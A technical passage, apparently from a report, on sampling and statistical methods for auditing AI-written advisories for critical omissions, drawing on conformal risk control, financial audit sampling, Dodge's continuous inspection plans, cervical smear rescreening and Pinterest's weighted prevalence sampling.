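The 15% limit applies to omissions as labelled, so it can't protect against those the labeller didn't recognise. Bedi and colleagues asked two clinicians to label 46 of the documents and recalculated the loss without changing the thresholds. On hospital-stay notes, the loss was 9.9% by one clinician's labels and 9.7% by the other's. On consultations, it was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by the first clinician's and 21.0% by the second's. GPT-5 had labelled only 18 of the 31 omissions that the second clinician found. The consultation figures are rough because they come from only 15 consultations.

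Random labelling mistakes are less of a worry. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets a model answer only when it is likely enough to be right. When 10% of the calibration labels were flipped at random, the model answered only 8.5% of questions but never exceeded its error limit. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports the same pattern for claims about images. When most labels are "correct", random flips mainly mislabel correct outputs as errors, so the detector looks worse than it is and calibration sets a stricter threshold.

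People who label omissions are likely to make a different mistake, overlooking some of them. Bedi and colleagues simulated this for hallucinations by hiding half of the labels. The share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 6–13% to 17–26%. It was highest, at 27%, for discharge summaries when the hidden labels were for hallucinations that GPT-5-mini also tended to accept. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could plausibly miss the same hallucinations because they come from the same family. Nobody ran the equivalent test for omissions. A service that uses a model to label its calibration set should at least have people relabel part of it and pick a scoring model from another family.

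### A loss for critical facts

Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, point out that a guarantee is only as informative as the loss it controls. They calibrate lists of suggested drugs and count a missing drug as less serious if the list includes a closely related one. Because an average can still hide one serious miss, they also propose a loss that averages only the worst part of each patient's list.

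Suppose an advisory omits ten facts and the detector finds all except the nitrate warning, which has a severity of 1. The average remaining severity is 0.1 across all ten omissions and 0.4 across the worst quarter, and the maximum is 1. Omissions can also be weighted. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives severe diagnoses more weight when calculating the share that a diagnostic assistant left out. If the nitrate warning had ten times the weight of each of the other nine facts, missing it alone would give a loss of 10/19, or about 0.53.

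A loss for CARE's test must stay between 0 and 1. It should also fall to 0 when the reviewer sees everything, and never rise when the rule shows the reviewer more, so that there is always a safe setting to fall back on. Bedi and colleagues left severity out because their datasets had no clinically validated weights, and any weights they invented would have been open to dispute. For a service with a completeness specification, the simplest choice is probably a loss of 1 if an advisory lacks a critical fact and the rule doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise.

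When omissions are rare, a detector can meet the limit while missing all of them. In the 600-an-hour service, 1% of advisories lack a critical fact. A detector that never flagged anything would have an average loss of 1%, which meets CARE's 15% limit and even a 1% limit. To catch at least 80% of the advisories that lack a critical fact, the service has to set α at 0.2%, which by the formula above takes at least 1,497 labelled advisories. About 15 of these would lack a critical fact, and the rule would have to flag every one. Reading all 1,497 would occupy all three reviewers for about 42 hours.

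Calibrating only on incomplete advisories takes just 14 examples to limit misses among them to 20%, but if 1% of advisories are incomplete, reviewers would have to read about 1,400 to find 14. Planting omissions is faster, but the limit then applies only to planted omissions, and Fox and colleagues' detectors behaved very differently on planted and real ones.

### When to recalibrate

The guarantee behind a limit of this kind no longer holds when the detector's inputs change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a related method that deletes doubtful claims from LLM answers, and found that its guarantee wasn't robust to shifted inputs or distracting material. CARE's omission thresholds held up better. When Bedi and colleagues moved them from one dataset to another, the loss stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5%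 in the other. They attribute this to the thresholds' wide safety margin on the original dataset. A service that has tuned its rule to just meet the limit wouldn't have that margin.

The hallucination threshold did worse, failing on 17.5% of summaries when it was calibrated on short discharge records and tested on long ones. A service should therefore recalibrate after any change to the writing model, scoring model, prompts or feeds, and before using the rule on a new type of advisory.

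Some changes arrive without notice, as when a laboratory starts reporting results in a new format. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose an alarm for such changes. People label a few outputs and a model labels many more. The method uses the outputs labelled by both to measure the model's labelling error and correct for it. The alarm goes off when a cautiously low estimate of the average loss since launch exceeds the original level plus a chosen tolerance. The method also caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

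In their test on an LLM that answered questions, each step had one human label and 15 machine labels. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true average crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or 530 with human labels alone. The 600-an-hour service has nearly the same ratio, since its reviewers read 36 advisories an hour and leave 564 unread. If they chose advisories at random and each step used one human label, a delay of 220 steps would last about six hours, and about 3,700 advisories would go out in that time. The service's alarm would probably take even longer, because critical omissions are much rarer than wrong answers and a long good record keeps the average low.

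## Random sampling and how much it can prove

The estimates and calibration methods described so far need randomly chosen advisories, but random sampling is a poor way to catch faulty ones. At the 600-an-hour service, the three reviewers read 36 advisories an hour, so they see only 6% of those that lack a critical fact. Catching half would take 25 reviewers on duty at all times, even if they never missed an omission.

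Random reading is much better at estimating how often omissions occur, and at revealing a fault that has suddenly spread through the output.

### Sudden, widespread faults

Suppose a software update breaks a template and 10% of advisories lose a field, such as the affected area. If reviewers check 36 randomly chosen advisories an hour, the chance that all of the first hour's advisories still have the field is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. If reviewers notice the gap only half the time, each review has a 5% chance of finding it, and the chance that they find nothing in the first hour is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. After two hours, that chance falls to 2.5%.

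On average, perfect reviewers would find the fault on their tenth review, about 17 minutes after the update. By then, the service would have written about 17 faulty advisories. If reviewers caught only half of the faulty advisories they checked, both the delay and the number of faulty advisories written would double.

Finding one omission doesn't prove that anything has changed, because at the usual 1% omission rate, reviewers find at least one in 30% of hours. They find two or more in only 5% of ordinary hours, but in 89% of hours when a fault affects 10% of advisories. Two advisories that lack the same field are even stronger evidence of a fault.

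Random sampling takes much longer to reveal a fault confined to a rare type of advisory, because that type is also rare in the sample. If the update breaks only the nitrate notices, and these make up 0.5% of the output, a random sample of 36 advisories has an 83% chance of containing none of them, so even a perfect reviewer would miss the fault. A service can review rare or risky types more often and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

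### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers who read many advisories and find nothing wrong still haven't shown that the fault rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the reviews are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the run rules out any rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving gives the limit at 95% confidence:

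upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean reviews needed to show that the rate is below p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If reviewers catch only a share s of omissions, they would find faults at a rate of s × p, so s × p replaces p.

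| Rate to rule out | Clean reviews, perfect reviewers | Hours at 36 an hour | Clean reviews, reviewers who catch half | Hours at 36 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 8 | 598 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 83 | 5,990 | 166 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 832 | 59,914 | 1,664 |

The detection rate s is an estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, uses the lower confidence limit on the share of planted errors that reviewers find. If reviewers found 15 of 30 planted omissions, that limit would be about 34%, and ruling out a 0.1% omission rate would take nearly 9,000 reviews with no omissions found.

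Tests of AI models often fall short of these numbers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 12% chance of giving none on that set. A test with no harmful answers still supports an upper limit of 0.14% on their rate, which is worth reporting even when it doesn't meet the target.

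Once reviewers find a fault, they need a larger sample to support the same limit on the fault rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) makes this point about tests of software that learns by trial and error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,740 reviews if reviewers find one fault and about 6,300 if they find two. The service must set its stopping rule before it starts, because the 95% confidence level doesn't hold if it keeps reviewing until the result looks good.

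A service also has to be far better than its target to have a good chance of passing a review with no faults found. If its true fault rate were 0.05%, half the target, reviewers who caught every fault would find none in 2,995 advisories only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

None of this helps a service where 1% of advisories lack a critical fact, because its reviewers will soon find one. They can estimate the rate instead. For a margin of plus or minus d at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

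n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If 1% of advisories are missing safety information, estimating that rate with a margin of error of half a percentage point takes about 1,520 reviews with no mistakes, or 42 hours. Reducing the margin to a quarter of a point takes about 6,090 reviews, or a week. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many advisories the service writes, as long as reviewers read only a small part of them, so a service that wrote 6,000 an hour would need about the same number.

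Statistics can't determine what rate of critical omissions is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls that a normative decision and compares it with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show by random sampling that no more than one advisory in a billion has a critical omission, the three reviewers would have to read three billion advisories without finding one, which would take them about 9,500 years. Any claim of a rate that low would have to rest on evidence about how the system works.

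### How financial auditors choose a sample size

Financial auditors have long had to judge thousands of transactions from a small sample. The UK Financial Reporting Council's 2023 *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* compared the methods of seven large audit firms and found that the firms chose a confidence level according to risk. The last column below applies those levels to advisories.

| Risk | Confidence the firms required | Clean reviews to show a rate below 0.1% |
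|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 2,302–2,995 |
| High | 80–90% | 1,609–2,302 |
| Medium | 70% | 1,204 |
| Low | 33–50% | 401–693 |

The FRC entered the same case into each firm's calculator. The case was a £31.5 million balance with significant risk, no other evidence, and a £1.2 million threshold for a serious error. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. The threshold is 3.8% of the balance, for which the rule of three gives a sample of 79.

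Samples for testing a company's internal controls were smaller still. For a control that operates many times a day, such as approval of a payment, firms tested 10 to 60 cases and usually planned for no failures. Two firms let staff allow for one failure if they raised the sample from 25 to 40. At 90% confidence, finding no failures in 25 cases or one in 40 rules out a failure rate above about 9%. That may be adequate for payment approvals when an auditor will also check the accounts in other ways, but it would be a very weak standard for nitrate warnings.

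Auditors often test a smaller sample when they have other evidence, and FRC inspectors found some of the worst mistakes in how they did this. Teams overestimated the other evidence, tested too few items to support a conclusion, and rarely wrote down their reasons. One example in the review adds 60% confidence from controls to 30% from a sample to reach 90%. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss a serious error is 40% × 70%, or 28%, so the combined confidence is only 72%. *R-BED* allows multiplying the chances of a miss in this way only with evidence that the checks are independent, such as separate code, data and vendors. An advisory service that cuts its random audit because it has a detector would need the same kind of evidence.

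The review also found that some teams recorded samples as random when they had picked them haphazardly, trying to avoid bias but following no set method. Reviewers who choose their own advisories may well prefer short ones. A random number generator should pick the advisories before anyone sees the text, and reviewers shouldn't be able to swap out a difficult one.

### Correcting for reviewers' errors

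When reviewers do find faults, the share they report differs from the true rate. They miss some omissions and sometimes report one in a complete advisory. With a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f,

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

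p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the three reviewers report nine omissions in a day's 864 reviews, or 1.04%. If they catch half of all omissions and raise no false alarms, the true rate is about 2.1%. If they also wrongly report 0.5% of complete advisories, the estimate drops to 1.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one of the assumed rates doesn't fit the data. When omissions are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly distort the estimate. A second person can check each reported omission against the source record, which takes little time for nine reports a day. The estimate then needs correcting mainly for the omissions reviewers missed.

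A detector can read every advisory, but correcting its flags in the same way is not a reliable substitute for the human reviews. The best setting that Fox and colleagues found for the long prompt on real notes had a detection rate (s) of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5.2%. At those rates, it would flag 5.47% of the service's advisories, and the formula would correctly return the true rate of 1%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 4.2%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 4.5%, and if it were 6.2%, the estimate would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula divides by s − f, so it magnifies any error in s or f when the two are close together.

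*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about 20% of known problem patterns in a live system for handling customers' transactions. It concludes that a 0% flag rate from such a judge can't set an upper limit on the true rate of problems without separate human data. Dividing the flag rate by the detection rate doesn't correct for missed problems here, because zero divided by 20% is still zero. Even with a large sample, the zero-failure formula would need the judge's detection rate for the faults now occurring, and the judge may miss some kinds entirely.

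Another method starts from the human audit and uses the detector to sharpen it:

estimate = rate in the audit + λ × (flag rate in the whole output − flag rate in the audit)

If the audited advisories attracted fewer flags than the rest, they probably also have fewer omissions, so the formula raises the estimate slightly. The weight λ depends on how strongly the flags correlate with the reviewers' findings. For the long prompt, at the rates above, the correlation is so weak that the adjustment would reduce the variance of the estimate by little more than 1%. The service could get the same benefit by reading about 12 more advisories a day.

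### When faults come in clusters

The sample sizes above treat each review as a separate piece of evidence. Faults in advisories often have a shared cause, such as a feed that fails for an hour or a laboratory that changes its codes. If reviewers read 12 consecutive advisories from one flood, the second to twelfth may add little to the first. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

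where m is the number of advisories read from each cluster and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how alike the advisories in a cluster are. With 250 runs of 12 advisories and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 reviews are worth about 1,430 independent ones. A clean result then supports an upper limit of 0.21% instead of 0.1%. If every advisory in a run stood or fell together, 3,000 reviews would be worth 250.

Picking each advisory at random from the whole output avoids this loss when the aim is to estimate last month's rate, but not when it is to predict next month's. Suppose the service checks 2,995 advisories drawn from 20 laboratories' feeds, finds no faults, and then connects more laboratories. If faults come from the way a laboratory reports its results, the relevant sample size is 20. Even if those 20 laboratories are typical, the upper limit on the share of laboratories with a faulty feed is 14%.

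*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to handle clusters and judging errors together. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly. To get a confidence interval for the share of similar pairs, they repeated the same steps 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping each paper's comments together, varied the two accuracy rates within their sampling error, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. An advisory service could use the same method, drawing whole floods or whole feeds instead of papers. The method assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the pairs, but the test set included no pairs of comments from two human reviewers.

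### Holding a batch and reading part of it

Under the random audits described so far, advisories go out regardless of what reviewers find. Factories have long used samples to decide whether to release products. In acceptance sampling by lot, an inspector holds a batch, checks a random sample from it, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provides tables for doing this with equipment for the Bell telephone system.

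The 600-an-hour service could hold each hour's output, read 36 advisories, and release the batch only if all 36 were complete. If six of the 600 lack a critical fact, the chance that the sample contains none of the six is

(564/600) × (563/599) × (562/598) × (561/597) × (560/596) × (559/595) = 0.69

The batch passes about 69% of the time, and when it does, all six faulty advisories go out. If reviewers catch half of the omissions in the advisories they read, the batch passes 83% of the time.

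When a batch fails, the three reviewers have to read the other 564 advisories, which would take them nearly 16 hours. Counting those extra reads, perfect reviewers would read 35% of the output on average and remove 31% of the faults. They would remove slightly more by reading a random 35% and releasing the rest. When each advisory has the same small chance of being faulty, finding a fault in the sample doesn't make the rest of that batch more likely to contain faults than any other batch.

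Batch sampling is more useful when a few batches are much worse than the others. A batch with 30 faulty advisories passes 15% of the time, and one with 60 passes about 2% of the time. But the first advisory in an hourly batch would wait up to two hours, one for the batch to fill and one for the reading, so the method is too slow for flood alerts. Ten-minute batches would shorten the wait, but reviewers would read only six of the 100 advisories in each batch, and a batch with ten faulty advisories would pass about half the time.

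The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), descends from a US military standard, according to *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026). The standard covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. Users choose an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of faulty items they consider acceptable, and look up a sample size. Under the standard's rules, inspectors tighten the test or stop accepting batches by sample if quality falls. After consistently good results they can take smaller samples, and the third edition, published in January, also lets them skip randomly chosen batches.

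An advisory service should be careful with that last option, because a good record under one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and tells users with several processes to apply it separately to each, so flood alerts and water notices would need separate samples. For ten types of advisory, showing a rate below 0.1% in each would take 29,950 reviews with no faults found, or about five weeks of the reviewers' time. The standard has separate provisions for critical faults and for inspectors' errors, which matter more here than in most factories.

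### Dodge's continuous plan

Batches make little sense for goods that come off a line one at a time. Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed an alternative in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943), now known as CSP-1. Applied to advisories, it works like this:

1. Read every advisory before release until i in a row are complete.
2. Then read only a randomly chosen fraction f, and release the others unread.
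3. When a reviewer finds a faulty advisory, correct it and go back to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out Dodge's formulas. If each advisory independently has a chance p of being faulty, the expected number written during step 1 is

u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

and the expected number written during step 2 is v = 1/(f × p). Reviewers read all of the u and a fraction f of the v. Over many cycles, the share of all advisories they read is

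F = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

Perfect reviewers catch and correct every fault in what they read, so the fault rate after release is p × (1 − F).

With i = 100, f = 5% and a fault rate of 1%, step 1 lasts for about 173 advisories and step 2 for about 2,000, of which reviewers read 100. They read 12.6% of all advisories, and the plan lowers the fault rate among released advisories only to 0.87%. At a fault rate of 5%, a run of 100 good advisories is so rare that step 1 lasts for about 3,360 advisories. Reviewers then read 90% of all advisories, and the fault rate among released advisories falls to about 0.5%.

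These results assume perfect inspection. Barnes, Hood and Giannini find in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk* that plans designed on that assumption don't necessarily reduce risk when inspectors miss things. Reviewers who catch half of omissions pass faulty advisories and also reach 100 apparently good ones too soon.

| Fault rate before review | Share read, perfect reviewers | Released fault rate | Share read, reviewers who catch half | Released fault rate |
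|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% | 8.0% | 0.96% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.5% | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 89.9% | 5.5% |

If reviewers catch every fault in the advisories they check, the fault rate among released advisories peaks at 1.5%, when 2.5% of advisories are faulty before review. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. The released rate stays within it for any steady fault rate before review. Designers usually set the limit first, then choose i and f to meet it.

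The limit is much weaker if the rate can change at any time. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit in that case, though a different one:

worst case = (1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For i = 100 and f = 5%, that is 19/120, or 15.8%. This assumes a process that produces no faulty advisories during the 100 of step 1 and only faulty ones afterward. Reviewers catch one in 20 of those, so an average of 19 get through before each catch. That average also applies to an ordinary accident, although critics objected that only a demon trying to outwit the inspector would produce the full pattern. If a feed fails during step 2, perfect reviewers will let through an average of 19 faulty advisories before they catch one, and reviewers who catch half of the faulty advisories they check will let through 39.

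Dodge chose f, the fraction of items inspected, based on how quickly the plan should detect a jump in the fault rate. If reviewers catch every fault in the advisories they read, the chance of missing a jump to a fault rate r over the next N advisories is (1 − f × r)^N. At the service that issues 600 advisories an hour, they would have to read about 10% of them, or 60 an hour, to have a 95% chance of detecting a jump to 5% within an hour.

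The three reviewers couldn't run the plan as described. They would need to read an average of 75 advisories an hour at the service's normal 1% fault rate, and 539 at 5%. Step 1 alone would take them nearly five hours, while about 2,700 other advisories piled up. The service would need extra reviewers on call, or a way to slow its output. If it can never read more than 6% of advisories, the formula for the released rate gives at least 0.94% at the normal fault rate, whatever the values of i and f. The plan's advantage comes from reading less when faults are rare and more when they are common, and a team that already reads as much as it can is unable to read more.

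Dodge and others later relaxed the rule for returning to reading everything. Under CSP-2, full reading resumes only if a second fault appears within the next k sampled items after the first. CSP-3 also checks the items immediately after the first fault, often four, to guard against a sudden failure. That would suit advisories, since a broken feed is likely to affect the next few too.

Australia uses continuous sampling at its border to check imports for pests and diseases. *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, from the government's agricultural research bureau, ABARES, describes a scheme in which inspectors check importers less often once those importers have a good record. The scheme is meant to cut costs on goods that officials already consider low-risk, which is a more modest aim than making a risky process safe.

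The Australian work also showed that dividing the faults found under these plans by the items inspected gives a biased estimate of the fault rate, because inspectors stop and start reading according to what they have found. Decrouez and Robinson derive the size of the bias in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*. With i = 100, f = 5% and a true rate of 0.5%, an estimate made after three cycles, or about a day of the service's output, would be roughly a tenth too high. At fault rates well above 1%, the estimate would be too low. A service can apply their correction, or run a small random audit at a constant rate and estimate from that alone.

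## Choosing the outputs most likely to be incomplete

At the 600-an-hour service, reviewers who choose advisories at random find one with a critical omission about every three hours. They would find more if a detector scored every advisory and they read the most suspicious ones. Few trials have compared these two ways of choosing AI-written text to review, but laboratories that read cervical smears made the same comparison in the 1990s, on thousands of slides.

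A technician called a cytotechnologist examines each smear under a microscope for cancer cells or earlier changes that could lead to cancer. Most smears are normal. The most dangerous error is reporting a smear as negative when it contains abnormal cells, because a doctor cannot tell from the report that this has happened.

### The US rule on negative smears

US regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 (current text on eCFR) requires laboratories to look for these errors. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists have read as negative. The reviewed cases must include both a random selection from the laboratory's whole caseload and some from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The laboratory can't report the selected cases until the review is finished.

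The regulation also limits each person to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. That allows 4.8 minutes a slide, close to the five minutes assumed here for an advisory. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory must re-examine any of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. An advisory service could do the same by rereading recent advisories from the same feed whenever it finds a critical omission.

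Mixing random cases with high-risk ones helps to catch errors but makes it harder to estimate how common they are. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review from the 1990s, lists results from one state laboratory. Rereading changed the result for 0.7% of negative smears in a random sample, the only one of the three groups that estimates the laboratory's overall error rate. The figure was 1.5% in a high-risk population and 13.6% among smears taken in the five years before a woman's diagnosis with a high-grade lesion or cancer.

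The false-negative rate also depends on the denominator. The 0.7% is a share of negative smears, but the same misses made up roughly 9% to 12% of the abnormal smears that the laboratory should have caught. With so many ways to choose the slides and calculate the rate, published false-negative rates ranged from under 1% to 93%.

### Letting a machine choose

NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC scored smears that people had already read as negative and picked out those most likely to be abnormal. The FDA approved it on September 29, 1995, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. In Vivo (1996) reports that the FDA approved it to replace random selection of slides, and that the agency overseeing laboratories confirmed the following March that laboratories could use it to choose slides for review.

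Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested the machine at six centres on 14,914 cases. Cytotechnologists reread every slide, so the researchers could also count the misses among slides with low scores. The 10% or so of slides with the highest scores contained 35% of all the misses, and 52% of the misses at the level of a low-grade lesion or worse. These shares are three to five times what a random tenth of the slides would contain.

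That is a large improvement for the same amount of reading, but a laboratory relying on it would still have released 65% of its misses, including nearly half of the more serious ones. The first author worked for NeoPath, but this is only a modest concern because the basic comparison is simple.

*Clinical Experience and Sensitivity of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports a better result from a hospital in Korea. Rereading all 1,680 negative cases turned up 37 misses, and 23 of them (62%) were in the tenth of cases that the machine chose. With so few misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 76%. A random tenth would be expected to contain 3.7 of the 37 misses, so the machine did about six times better than random selection, not about eight times better as the paper states.

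The hospital also used the machine on 18,592 cases in routine work, where it helped staff find only 38 misses. If misses had been as common as in the 1,680 cases, there would have been about 400, and a machine that picked out 62% of them would have flagged about 250 for review. The routine cases may have contained fewer misses, or staff may have reread abnormal slides and passed them again. A detector only selects what people read, so an omission still gets through if the reader doesn't see it.

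### A quick look at every smear

British laboratories gave every negative smear a second look of about a minute, instead of fully rereading a tenth of them. Castanon (2020) reports in *Technological advances* that all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were doing this by 1999.

*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Arbyn and Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of these quick reviews. Full rereading is more sensitive, but a quick look at all negative smears found 4.7 times as many extra abnormalities as fully rereading a random 10% of them, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones. These ratios imply that the quick look caught about 47% of the abnormalities that fully rereading every negative smear would have caught, and about 79% of the high-grade ones. Quick reviewers also flagged nearly 3% of normal smears, and only about one in eleven of their suspicions proved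 right.

At a minute a slide, the British method takes about as long as fully rereading a fifth of the slides, or twice as long as rereading the tenth that AutoPap selects. It seems to have found more for the time spent, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different laboratories. However, Gill (2012) argues in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment submitted to a US advisory committee, that no form of rapid review improves screening in a measurable and lasting way.

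For the 600-an-hour service, one minute per advisory would take ten reviewers, and it has three.

### From smears to advisories

This evidence is more than 25 years old, and screening has since changed. The FDA approved AutoPap for first readings in May 1998 after a study of more than 25,000 slides, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. Castanon reports that a later computer system in Wales cut the manual check to about 20% of the samples it identified as negative. Since September 2018 the Welsh programme has tested first for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. US guidelines announced in January 2026 also make HPV testing the preferred option for women aged 30 to 65 but keep the smear test for women aged 21 to 29, according to HealthDay's *New Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines Give Women More Options*. The 10%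 rule still applies to laboratories that read smears.

The differences between a smear and an advisory matter more than the age of the trials. A smear is the source record, and the report on it is a single judgement. The second reader only has to search the slide for abnormal cells, which look much the same from one patient to the next. Someone checking an advisory has to search the source record, decide which facts matter, and then check that the text includes them. A quick look might be enough for a short water notice drawn from a small feed, but it would be of little use for a hospital summary based on 580 sentences.

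AutoPap also checked the work of people, who make different mistakes from a machine. A detector built on an LLM may miss the same facts as the LLM that wrote the advisory. So a service shouldn't expect a threefold to fivefold gain just because AutoPap achieved one. It has to measure its own detector, which requires reading some of the advisories the detector passes.

### Weighting what reviewers find

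Targeted review and random audit can share the same reviewers. Each advisory gets a chance of review that depends on its score, and the service corrects for the unequal chances afterwards:

1. Run the detector on every advisory and store the score.
2. Convert the score into a chance of review. Suspicious advisories get a high chance, but none gets a chance of zero.
3. Let a random number generator decide whether a person reads the advisory, and record the chance it used.
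4. When estimating the omission rate, divide each finding by the recorded chance.

As a formula,

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of advisories written, and the sum covers only those that people read. For each of these, yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer found a critical omission and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the advisory's chance of being read. An omission in an advisory with a one-in-ten chance of being read counts as ten, because on average nine others like it went unread. If some advisories had no chance of being read, the sample could not represent them.

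Suppose the service's detector flags 20 advisories an hour, including two of the six that lack a critical fact. These invented rates are close to the benchmark performance of Fox and colleagues' pipeline. The reviewers read all 20 flagged advisories and a random 16 of the other 580, and for simplicity they never miss an omission. A day might go like this:

| Group | Written | Read | Chance of review | Omissions found | Weight | Estimated omissions |
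|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 480 | 100% | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 13,920 | 384 | 2.76% | 3 | 36.25 | 109 |
| Total | 14,400 | 864 | – | 51 | – | 157 |

The estimate is 157 omissions in 14,400 advisories, or 1.1%, and the true figure is 144, or 1%. Dividing the 51 omissions by the 864 reviews would give 5.9%, far too high because the reviewers mostly read suspicious advisories. Counting only the flagged omissions would give 0.3%, far too low. The detector flagged 48 of the estimated 157 omissions, so its estimated detection rate is 31%, compared with a true rate of 33%.

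The three omissions in the bottom group account for more than two thirds of the estimate, so one more or one fewer would change it by a quarter of a percentage point. If the reviewers read only two unflagged advisories an hour, each omission they found there would count as 290 omissions and add two percentage points to that day's estimate. The daily estimates would still be right on average, but they would be of little use until the service had pooled many days.

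How the reviewers should divide their time depends on what they are meant to achieve. The table below assumes the same detector and the same 36 reviews an hour.

| Plan | Flagged read per hour | Unflagged read per hour | Omissions caught per day | 95% margin of error after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | About 1 | About 35 | 9 | ±0.24 points |
| Most precise estimate | 4 | 32 | 15 | ±0.22 points |
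| Read every flag | 20 | 16 | 51 | ±0.30 points |

Reading every flagged advisory catches nearly six times as many omissions as ignoring the flags, but makes the estimate somewhat less precise. That looks like a good tradeoff for a service that holds flagged advisories until someone has read them. For the most precise estimate, reviewers would read only a fifth of the flagged advisories, because most omissions, and the uncertainty in the estimate, come from the unflagged ones.

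The calculation depends on accurate records of each advisory's chance of being reviewed. If reviewers fall behind and skip the longest advisories, those advisories have a lower chance of review than recorded, and the estimate will be wrong by an unknown amount.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run a large system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Its existing safety models give each post a risk score, and the chance that the post enters the sample is proportional to

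views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection. New posts without a score get a typical score, such as the day's median. The estimate then divides each selected post's result by that post's chance of selection.

For three types of violation, using the scores put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts into a sample of the same size as selection by views alone. But leaning too hard on the scores backfires. In a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as that, because a few low-scoring posts with huge weights then dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues watch for this with an effective sample size:

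effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

When every flagged output from the 600-an-hour service is reviewed, the 864 daily reviews have an effective sample size of about 411 by this formula. That figure is too low because the formula ignores the information the flags provide about where omissions are. The margin of error is the same as for a random sample of about 590.

The researchers also made the simulated risk scores worse while leaving the posts unchanged. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but its confidence interval widened by up to 63%. A major advantage of weighting by known chances is that a deteriorating detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it up or down. Reviewers will also catch fewer omissions as the detector deteriorates, and weighting doesn't prevent that.

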